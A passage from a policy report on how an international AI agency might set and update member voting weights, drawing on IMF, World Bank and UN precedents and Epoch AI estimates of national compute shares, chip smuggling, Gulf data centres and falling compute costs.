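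A formula would treat the Chinese and Gulf data centres alike. This is fairer to the dependent state, but it may give too few votes to the state that could leave.

### What bargaining has achieved

Negotiators can adjust quotas without a new formula, as they did at the IMF in 2006. Its members agreed on selective increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which were all clearly under-represented. Together the increases added only 1.8% to total quotas, so the American share fell only from about 17.4% to 17.1%. The measure passed with about 90% of the votes, although India and Brazil were among those that opposed it.

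The increases took effect quickly because no other member's quota changed. Unlike with the 2010 package, the US government did not need Congress to approve a larger American contribution. A small, targeted change can therefore avoid legislative approval, the stage at which larger ones have stalled. But members choose which countries benefit, so a country with little influence may have to wait.

Negotiators can also let a member keep its veto as its voting share falls, by raising the majority a decision requires. In 1989 the World Bank's members raised the majority needed for treaty amendments from 80% to 85%. The American share could then fall below 20% without ending the American veto, which made room for Japan's larger share. An AI agency could do the same for an incumbent that was losing voting weight.

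Defenders of negotiation also argue that it can protect the poorest members. A formula that mainly measures GDP favours large economies, and low-income countries hold only about 2% of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm. In its reviews, the bank protects low-income countries from losing voting weight, along with lower-middle-income countries that hold less than 0.4% of the shares. Negotiation lets members at different levels of development weigh such protection against other aims.

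But bargaining has not reliably protected these countries. Vestergaard and Wade report that low-income countries as a group lost votes in the second phase of the World Bank's 2008–2010 reforms, despite repeated assurances that they would not. Before the reforms, basic votes had shrunk from more than 10% of the total to 2.8% as the bank issued new shares. The 2008 reforms only partly reversed that decline.

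At the IMF, a rule now protects the poorest members better than bargaining does. The 2008 reform tripled basic votes and fixed them as a percentage of all votes. Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that Ethiopia has 0.06% of quotas but 0.09% of the votes. Protecting the poorest members is therefore more a reason to put a floor in the formula than a reason to bargain over every update.

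Contributions are a better reason to require consent. One percentage point of IMF quotas is worth about SDR 4.8 billion (the IMF's unit of account), or roughly $6.4 billion. If China's share rose from 6.4% to 14% at the current total, it would have to contribute almost $50 billion more. Few governments would accept an annual calculation that could require them to pay that much. The World Bank's lending also depends on shareholders that can support its AAA credit rating, so members have reason to ask whether a rising shareholder will pay.

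How far this applies to an AI agency depends on how much members must pay for their votes. A joint laboratory that asked members for tens of billions of dollars would need their consent to larger contributions, or a market in shares like Intelsat's. An inspectorate with a small budget could recalculate votes every year without charging anyone much, and it could set dues separately, as the new coffee agreement does. Rewarding contributions may still be useful there, because a country with little compute could gain votes by helping to pay for inspections if part of the formula counted that money.

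### A limit on misalignment

Vestergaard and Wade propose misalignment limits, which would cap how far a member's share could differ from its calculated share. In their best-case scenario for the World Bank, the limits would accompany a rule on responsible shareholding and an open process for choosing the bank's president. Members could still bargain over exact shares, but they could not leave a large gap in place indefinitely.

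If *c* is a member's calculated share and *m* is the permitted deviation, its actual share *w* would have to satisfy

*(1 − m)c ≤ w ≤ (1 + m)c*.

If the allowed deviation were 25%, for example, a member with a calculated share of 20% could hold anything from 15% to 25%. If it held 12%, it would have to receive at least three more percentage points, but not necessarily the full eight that would bring it to 20%.

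Applying the same 25% limit to the IMF would require China's quota share to rise from 6.4% to about 10.5%, given its calculated share of 14%. If all other members gave up the same proportion of their shares, the American quota share would fall from 17.4% to about 16.7%, leaving the United States with 15.8% of the votes, enough to keep its veto. Other under-represented members would also have claims to larger shares, so the real margin above the veto threshold would be smaller. Still, a limit like this could correct much of the largest gap without removing the American veto, which the United States has most reason to protect.

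The limit should not apply to basic votes, because otherwise a country with very little compute would lose nearly all of them. The treaty could apply it only to the votes that the formula distributes.

The consequence of crossing the limit matters more than where the limit is set. The World Bank already publishes each member's misalignment, but incumbents can ignore it because correcting it takes 75% of the votes. A limit would have the same weakness if members had to vote on each correction. The treaty would need to require that the member's share move automatically to the edge of the permitted range, and exempt that transfer from pre-emptive rights.

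A misalignment limit can also conflict with a change limit. The Diriyah principles favour gradual change, and an AI agency might set a rule that no member's weight may move by more than two percentage points in one update. Suppose a member has 12% of the votes and its calculated share jumps from 12% to 20% between updates. The misalignment limit requires at least 15%, while the change limit allows only 14%. Quotas based on GDP will seldom produce such a jump in five years, but shares of compute could, so an AI treaty would have to specify which limit prevails.

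## How fast national AI capacity is shifting: China, the Gulf and falling compute costs

A country's share of the world's AI compute can change by several percentage points in a year, because the total is growing so fast that most of the chips in use are new. Shares of world output or population seldom change by more than one point in a year.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

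At that rate, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A country that began the year with 10% of the world's compute and bought 20% of the new chips would end it with 16% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%). The yearly population updates at the Council of the EU are tiny by comparison.

### What the estimates measure

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100s. The comparison normally uses the speed of 8-bit calculations, which leaves out differences in memory and in how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year by the 8-bit measure, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A formula based on capacity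 to run agents would give more votes to countries with the newest systems.

A treaty would also have to specify whether it counts new chips or all chips. The doubling time of seven months that Epoch AI published in January 2026 is for new sales, while the nine months it published the previous October was for the total stock, which it says had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Most companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue and uses other evidence for the rest. For the last quarter of 2024, the 90% range for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 580,000 to 797,000 chips, or about 15% either side of the central estimate. The range for Huawei's Ascend 910C in mid-2024 is much wider, from half to twice the central estimate, and Epoch AI calls even this range "relatively unprincipled" because it has no model of Huawei's revenue.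 The data are therefore weakest for China, whose share members would probably dispute most.

Epoch AI covers only the largest chip designers, and buyers may not install delivered chips for some time. Sales figures are good enough to show how fast world capacity is growing, but to calculate national votes, an agency would also need to know where the chips went.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks AI chips through customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Of the existing measures, this comes closest to what a formula needs, because it covers whole countries and relies largely on records that governments already keep.

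An older method counts known clusters of chips one by one. By this count, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. However, *US vs China*, an anonymous website that reuses the data, notes that the clusters make up only 10–20% of the world total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information is available about China's computing infrastructure. Measuring chips by the electricity they need gives China about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so this measure slightly overstates China's share of computing power.

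Smuggling could change the Chinese figure by more than any of these choices. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains and one from the resale market inside China. It concludes that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. On these figures, China had about 12% of the world's compute, or 9% at the low end of the smuggling range and 17% at the high end.

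Customs data record some of these chips, depending on which country's records one uses. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz finds this gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). An agency would credit these servers to China if it used importers' records, but would credit most of them to Malaysia if it used exporters' records. Customs data are therefore more useful for checking members' declarations than as the only input to a formula.

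### What China can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million, so Huawei's 2026 output is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips. But each Huawei chip is much weaker. Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimates. China's total output is somewhat larger than Huawei's because Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others also design AI chips.

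Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That is slower growth than in the number of chips, which nearly doubles.

One of two bottlenecks limiting China's AI capacity is the manufacture of processors. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this lead until 2030. Huawei can compensate by using more silicon in each chip, but larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect.

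The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies have only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how Huawei gets around the shortage:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese suppliers can provide | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
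| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If votes depended on chip production, the agency would have to decide whether a Huawei processor with Korean memory counts as fully Chinese. If it counted these processors that way, China would get votes for chips it could not keep making without more foreign parts.

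Indigenization, the replacement of imported chips and equipment with domestic ones, could therefore move fast without changing China's share much. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Huawei's output would grow roughly eightfold over those two years, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year, but Nvidia's would also grow about fourfold. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei would be at 1.4% of Nvidia's level in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

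In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese memory production expands 18-fold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But a country whose output grows at least twelvefold in two years would want its votes to reflect that growth before a review in, say, 2033.

### Imports that two governments control

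Imports can raise China's compute much faster than its factories can. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the United States had previously allowed. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

The Chinese government then let in some H200s, and several large internet companies obtained roughly 10,000 each, but by November 2026 it had not approved imports on a large scale. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong that month, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) summarises in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

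An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong match about eight months of Huawei's output. They would add roughly 30% to the compute China had at the end of 2025. If an agency recalculated votes once a year, China's share of the votes could depend on whether an import permit came before or after the cut-off date. Counting only installed chips would at least prevent a country from gaining votes for chips still in storage. The definition of territory matters too, because Hong Kong keeps its own customs records.

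### Why better models need not mean more compute

China is much closer to the United States in AI model quality than in chips. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier.

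| Measure | China's position |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei makes about a quarter as many as Nvidia |
| Compute of those chips | Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | About 4% of the American total |
| AI compute received or made since 2022 | About 10% of the world total |
| Best open-weight model in mid-2026 | About three months behind closed models |

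*US vs China* puts investment at $12.4 billion for China and $285.9 billion for the United States. These figures leave out government money, which probably matters more in China.

These measures differ because chip production depends on Chinese factories, while installed compute also includes imported and smuggled chips, many of them bought years ago. Model quality depends on researchers and training methods as well as compute, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. Software also affects how useful a chip is. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to continue to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. A count based on peak speed therefore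 probably overstates how useful China's domestic chips are.

The measures may also keep diverging. China's share of chip output could shrink once the foreign memory runs out, even as its installed compute grows through imports. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's compute will reach around 15% by 2031.

Estimates of model quality disagree too much to be a basis for votes, although quality might seem the fairest basis because it is closest to what people mean by AI capability. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, but its *Data Insights* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source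 AI?* finds that it was widest, at almost ten months, in December 2024.

There is also no obvious way to convert a three-month lag into a share of votes. An open-weight model does not really belong to one country, since any member with enough chips can run it. Model quality is useful as a warning that compute no longer tracks capability, but it should not enter the formula directly.

### The Gulf: planned gigawatts and working chips

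In the Gulf, the largest gap is between what companies have announced and what they have built. At the end of 2025 the projects looked like this:

| Stage | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Microsoft had chips equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, among other smaller sites | The American company Groq ran about 19,000 of its own chips in Dammam |
| Under construction | Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | First sites of Humain, a state-backed company, at up to 100 megawatts each |
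| Announced | A 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 by 2034, all from Humain |

Microsoft's chips come to only about 7,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does not track Groq, so its chip data leaves out Groq's chips. A formula that used a private research group's data would have the same gaps, and a single gap could remove most of a small member's measured capacity.

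Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend on American export licences. In November 2025 the United States authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, Saudi Arabia's Humain and G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE. Each company's allowance equals roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, about 0.5% of the world total in the AI Index. At 4-bit precision, where the newest chips perform best, it equals about 120,000. A 5-gigawatt campus could hold many times as much, but filling it would require more licences and more money.

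A ranking published by the chart site Voronoi (2025) puts the UAE second in the world, far ahead of China, with more than a quarter of all compute. It lists the UAE as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents and about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be more than 120 times as fast as an H100, and the UAE's total would exceed the AI Index's figure for the whole world. The ranking almost certainly includes unfinished projects. If announced capacity counted towards votes, governments would have an incentive to announce more.

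The Gulf's eventual share is hard to predict. Europe 2031 assigns around 11% of the world's compute in 2031 to all countries outside the United States, China and Europe, and warns that their multi-gigawatt projects may be riskier than American or European ones. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have to share that 11% with India, Japan, Malaysia and others. Even a few per cent would be a large increase for the two Gulf states, but far less than their announcements suggest.

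The 2026 war in the Middle East added another risk. In March, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud facilities rather than large AI clusters. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global compute build-out, but could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

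A yearly count of working chips would reduce the votes of a country whose data centres had been bombed. The treaty could let that country keep its previous count for a year or two while it rebuilt, so that an attacker could not also take away its votes.

### Which state gets the credit

American companies own or use many of the chips in the Gulf, so the Gulf states' measured capacity depends heavily on whether the formula assigns chips by location, ownership or use. Stargate UAE, for example, is in Abu Dhabi, but G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

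Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and 600,000 of them are in one Gulf state. American companies own 400,000 of these and local companies own 200,000. Customers in the country use 60,000. The state has 3% of the world's compute by location, 1% by ownership and 0.3% by use. The choice of measure can therefore change the state's share tenfold, which is more than any plausible measurement error would.

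Measured by location, the United States has received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The two shares are similar, but the 71% includes those companies' data centres abroad and leaves out every other American owner, so the full American share by ownership must be higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) shows that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's compute, more than twice the share located in China.

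Use is the hardest to measure. Most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI, and customers can change providers quickly. Colossus 1, for example, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Both companies are American, so this does not affect national shares, but it would if the customer were Chinese. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of compute, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre in another country and work on it remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes a similar caveat about its national figures. Counting capacity by user would probably raise China's share, but the agency would need every cloud company's customer records to find out by how much.

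Counting chip production raises a similar problem. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. A formula that counted chips by factory location would give most of the credit to Taiwan, which China would almost certainly not accept as a member state. Most of the credit would go to the United States if the formula used the chip designer's headquarters instead.

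*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where companies are based and where their activities take place across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. A headquarters or factory in a country does not by itself prove that the government controls the activity.

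Location is probably the best rule for an inspectorate, because the host government has to let inspectors in and can shut a site down. The registry in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would record location. Ownership makes more sense for a joint laboratory that members pay for. A treaty could also split the credit equally between host and owner, which would give the Gulf state in the example 2%. An equal split reflects both governments' ability to interfere with the data centre, but an American-owned data centre in the United States would count fully for the United States, while one in Abu Dhabi would count only half for the UAE.

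### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Compute becomes cheaper as chip designers increase the performance a dollar buys and researchers find methods that need fewer calculations for the same result.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The cost of a given calculation therefore falls by about a third a year. The improvement has been uneven, with performance per dollar rising 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. These figures are based on peak performance and the price of the chip alone, excluding the server and data centre around it. They also use cost prices for Google's and Amazon's chips, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

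The rate for algorithms is much less certain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The underlying research covers language models only up to 2023, so the current rate may be different. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Together with the hardware trend, it makes the same result about 4.2 times cheaper each year and roughly 1,300 times cheaper after five years. But the five-year figure is only about 140 if halving takes 14 months and about 30,000 if it takes 5, a range too wide for any treaty to safely write the rate into a formula.

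The price users pay for a given level of AI performance is also falling, and faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But prices include companies' profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how much capacity a country has.

A count in H100-equivalents includes hardware improvements, because a faster chip counts for more, but it leaves out better algorithms. The omission doesn't affect countries' shares if they all use the same methods. But suppose one country has 80% of the chips and another has 20%, and the first country's companies keep secret a method that doubles what they get from each chip. The first country then has 89% of the useful capacity (160/180) but still 80% of the count.

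### When a uniform fall in cost matters

If every country's capacity doubles, each country's share stays the same, because the world total doubles too. A uniform fall in cost therefore gives no member a claim to more votes by itself, but it does mean that new purchases reduce an old lead faster. Suppose one country has 80 units of compute, another has 20, and both spend the same amount on chips. If each can afford 25 more units, the shares become 70% and 30%. If chips cost half as much, each can afford 50 more, and the shares become 65% and 35%.

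Compute costs are falling unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, though the two chips may provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips gets less computing speed for its money, so equal spending would not give China an equal share of new compute.

A formula also needs a minimum size for the clusters it counts, since no agency can inspect every computer. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the registration threshold at the capacity of 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $416,000 at 2025 prices, but the same capacity will cost about $57,000 in 2030 if the hardware trend continues. Seven of Google's TPUv7 chips already exceed the threshold. An inspectorate that began with companies and large laboratories would gradually have to cover ordinary offices as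 well.

A fixed minimum cluster size can change countries' measured shares of compute when their real shares stay the same. Suppose the minimum is 16 H100-equivalents, and one country has a single cluster of 100 while another has ten clusters of 10. Only the first country's compute counts. If every cluster then doubles in size, both countries have 200 H100-equivalents in clusters above the minimum, and the second country's measured share rises from zero to half. An automatic update would record this as a large shift in capacity, although each country had half the compute all along.

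The treaty could instead tie the minimum to the world total. Sixteen H100s were about a millionth of the 17.1 million in the AI Index, so the treaty could specify a millionth and let the number rise. For large sites, it could use a percentage of the biggest data centre's capacity. That record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of it was about 1,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By November 2026 it was over 11,000, judging from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates that the Chinese data centre has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the American record-holder, Colossus 2.

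Under a moving minimum, poorer members' clusters eventually drop out of the count if they grow more slowly than the world total. The treaty could avoid this by using the minimum only to decide which sites to inspect, and letting members declare their smaller sites as a national total.

### The EU's adjustable threshold

The EU's AI Act has a fixed number of this kind and a procedure for changing it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter oversight, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a record size in September 2024, could do that many calculations in about three days, and a cluster with the capacity of Colossus 2 could do them in about six hours.

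As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can afford enough compute to reach this threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, so legislators who wanted to regulate only the most advanced models would have to raise it. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halves every eight months, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would need about an eighth as many two years later and fall below the threshold. Legislators who wanted to keep regulating models of that capability would have to lower it. An AI agency would need to decide which of these purposes its own minimum serves before it could update it sensibly.

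The Act leaves this judgement to the European Commission. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Blocking it requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a few governments cannot do so alone.

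But the procedure starts only when the Commission acts, and the Act sets no date by which it must change the number. An AI agency could give its secretariat the same power over minimum cluster sizes and the factors for comparing chips, and add a yearly deadline. Members might accept this more readily for technical numbers than for votes, although changing those numbers can also change votes if the formula is based on compute.

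## The same data under different updating rules

Agencies that count the same chips can assign very different voting weights. One might use last year's count alone. Another might average several years, limit how much a weight can change in one update, or keep the old weights until members agree on new ones.

### A general formula

Most of these choices fit into one calculation. Let *q*ᵢ(*t*) be member *i*'s measured capacity in year *t*, and *Q*(*t*) the capacity of all members together. The member's share of capacity is

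*s*ᵢ(*t*) = *q*ᵢ(*t*)/*Q*(*t*).

The base period covers the *k* years before the vote, so the member's average share is

*a*ᵢ(*t*) = [*s*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + … + *s*ᵢ(*t* − *k*)]/*k*.

Basic votes make up a share *b* of the total, divided equally among *n* members. The calculated share is then

*c*ᵢ(*t*) = *b*/*n* + (1 − *b*)*a*ᵢ(*t*).

No calculated share may exceed a ceiling *C*. If one does, the other members divide the excess in proportion to their own calculated shares.

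The last step applies the change limit *d*, the most percentage points by which any member's weight may move in one update. If *w*ᵢ(*t*) is the member's voting weight in year *t*, then

*w*ᵢ(*t*) = *w*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + *λ*[*c*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(*t* − 1)].

Here *λ* is the fraction of the way that every member moves towards its calculated share. It equals 1 if no member is due to move by more than *d*. Otherwise it is *d* divided by the largest move due. If the limit *d* is two percentage points and the largest move due is a loss of six, *λ* is one-third. The member due to lose six points then loses two, and a member due to gain three gains one. Because all members move by the same fraction, the votes still add up to 100%.

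Fixed votes correspond to *λ* = 0 in every year. In a negotiated review, *λ* stays at 0 until the members agree to raise it.

### Ten illustrative years

The path below is an illustration, not a forecast. Over ten years, the leader's share of capacity falls from 70% to 50%, a challenger's rises from 15% to 30%, and a newcomer's rises from 2% to 8%. The other countries, which vote as one bloc, fall from 13% to 12%. Shares change fastest in the middle years. From year 0 to year 10, the leader has 70, 69, 68, 66, 63, 60, 57, 54, 52, 51 and 50%. The other shares change on the same schedule, so each is halfway through its change in year 5.

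There are no basic votes and no ceiling, and shares were steady before year 0. Each year's votes are calculated from data through the previous year. The gap is the share of all votes that would have to be reallocated for votes to match capacity in that year.

| Updating rule | Leader's votes in year 10 | Average gap, years 1–10 (points) | Gap in year 10 (points) | Largest single change (points) |
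|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed votes, or a five-year review that the leader blocks | 70% | 11.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Yearly recalculation | 51% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Four-year average of shares | 53.5% | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Yearly recalculation with a two-point change limit | 54% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Five-year review that members approve | 60% | 6.3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

The leader can block the review even if new weights need only a simple majority, since it has 70% of the votes. If it agrees to the review, it loses ten percentage points at once when the new weights start in year 6, and the gap then begins to grow again.

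Averaging over four years smooths out fluctuations but only delays a trend, so it does not reduce the largest change here. The leader loses three points of capacity a year for four years in a row, and once all four are in the base period, its average also falls by three points a year.

A change limit protects the leader better and leaves a smaller average gap, but votes would not catch up with capacity until year 12. This works only because the limit of two points a year matches the leader's average rate of decline. With a limit of one point, the leader would still have 61% of the votes in year 10, and the gap would be 11.6 points, more than half as large as with fixed votes. A limit well below the long-run pace of change therefore lets votes fall far behind capacity.

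The updating rule also determines who can block decisions. In an agency where major decisions need 75% of the votes, the challenger gets a veto once it has more than 25%. It reaches that point in year 8 under yearly recalculation, and in year 9 under either the average or the change limit. Under fixed votes or a five-year review, it doesn't get a veto within the ten years.

A 40% ceiling on any member's share of the votes would change who loses. The leader would keep exactly 40% throughout, because its share of capacity stays above that level. The challenger would rise from 30% to 36% and the newcomer from 4% to 9.6%. The small countries would drop from 26% to 14.4%, although their share of capacity barely falls. They would lose votes that they had only because the leader was so far above the ceiling.

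Contributions to the UN's regular budget have a similar ceiling, 22%, which lowers the bill of one member, the United States. According to UN figures published in 2024, the ceiling shifted 8.5 percentage points of the budget onto other members in 2007–2009 but only 0.8 points in 2016–2018. When the leader's uncapped share falls toward the ceiling, less is shifted to other members, so they benefit if the ceiling applies to dues but lose if it applies to votes.

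### Averaging quantities or shares

The coffee agreement also uses a four-year average, but it averages each country's trade in bags before working out the shares. The order hardly matters for coffee because total trade is nearly flat. The International Coffee Organization's *Base de calcul de la répartition initiale des voix* (2025) records importing members' combined imports as 104.0 million bags in 2021 and 104.8 million in 2024. The latest year supplied 25.1% of the four-year total, close to an equal share.

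Copying this rule for AI capacity would have a very different effect. If the world total grows by a factor *G* every year, the latest year's influence on a four-year average of quantities is

(1 − 1/*G*)/(1 − 1/*G*⁴).

With growth of 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales since 2024, the four years are weighted 1 : 2.5 : 6.25 : 15.625, so the latest year has about 62% of the influence and the earliest about 4%. Averaging the yearly shares instead gives each year a weight of 25%.

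Suppose a country has 2% of the world's capacity for three years and 8% in the fourth. Averaging shares gives it 3.5% of the votes, and averaging quantities gives it 5.7%. On the ten-year path, averaging quantities would also make votes follow capacity more closely, with an average gap of 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.0. But a leader that had accepted the treaty because a four-year average sounded gradual would get much less protection than it expected.

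The amount of protection would also depend on how fast the whole industry grew. At the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2023, the latest year would account for 83% of the influence. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, its share would fall to 42%. Changes in growth would therefore lengthen or shorten the effective base period without any amendment to the treaty.

The newest figures are often the least reliable as well. According to the United Nations, in December 2023 its statisticians had to estimate 2022 national income for 36 member states, but 2017 income for only four. An average of quantities would give the most influence to the year with the weakest data.

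Averaging members' shares over four years can delay changes in votes too much if the agency counts every installed chip. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of it. The latest stock makes up a quarter of the average, so those purchases determine only 15% of a member's calculated share. A two-year average would raise this to 30%.

The UN's members have argued over a similar detail. Since 2001 the UN has calculated one set of budget shares from three years of income data and another from six, and averaged the two. Some members of its Committee on Contributions, which advises on the shares, wanted to average the income data first and calculate the shares once. They called this a simplification, but tests gave slightly different shares, and other members wanted to keep the existing order. An AI treaty should therefore state the order of the steps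 and include a worked example.

The length of the base period should also fit the timetable for updates. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (1996) recommends a base period that is a multiple of the time between updates, so that no year counts more often than another. If reviews took place every five years and used a four-year base period, one year in five would never count. A government could put off switching on new chips or exporting old ones in that year without losing votes.

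### The UN's experience with change limits

From 1986 to 1998, the UN limited how much a member's share of the budget could change from one three-year period to the next. This is an imperfect precedent for voting shares because members usually want lower dues and more votes. But both sets of shares must add up to 100%, so the arithmetic is the same.

The idea goes back to 1979, when the General Assembly asked for ways to prevent excessive changes. It suggested a limit in per cent, a limit in percentage points, or both, according to a later United Nations report. The distinction matters for small members. If a member's weight could grow by at most 5% of its current value each year, the newcomer in the example would need 29 years to go from 2% to 8%. With a limit of two percentage points a year, it would need three years.

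The UN limited changes in a member's share of the budget both by percentage and by percentage points, and applied whichever limit was stricter. Its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (1988) lists eight brackets. If a member paid more than 5% of the budget, its share could change by at most 5% of its current value or 0.75 percentage points. If it paid 3.21%, its share could change by up to 0.24 points. At 0.75 points every three years, the leader in the example would need about 80 years to go from 70% to 50%.

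Such tight limits let errors build up. Some of the committee's members said in 1988 that each new application of the limits further distorted certain countries' shares. The order of the steps made things worse, because the committee applied the limits after reducing the measured income of countries with heavy foreign debts, which cancelled much of the relief. In an AI agency, a change limit could similarly undo a correction for chips that a country had double-counted, if the treaty put the limit last and made no exception for corrected errors.

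Removing the limits was difficult too. The General Assembly halved their effect for 1995–1997 before ending them, and gave some developing countries extra protection from the resulting increases. Turkey faced an increase but did not qualify for this protection because it had not benefited from the limits in the preceding period. It complained, and the committee rejected the complaint. The limits had no effect from 2001, and in June 2025 the committee again agreed that the method should not include limits, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

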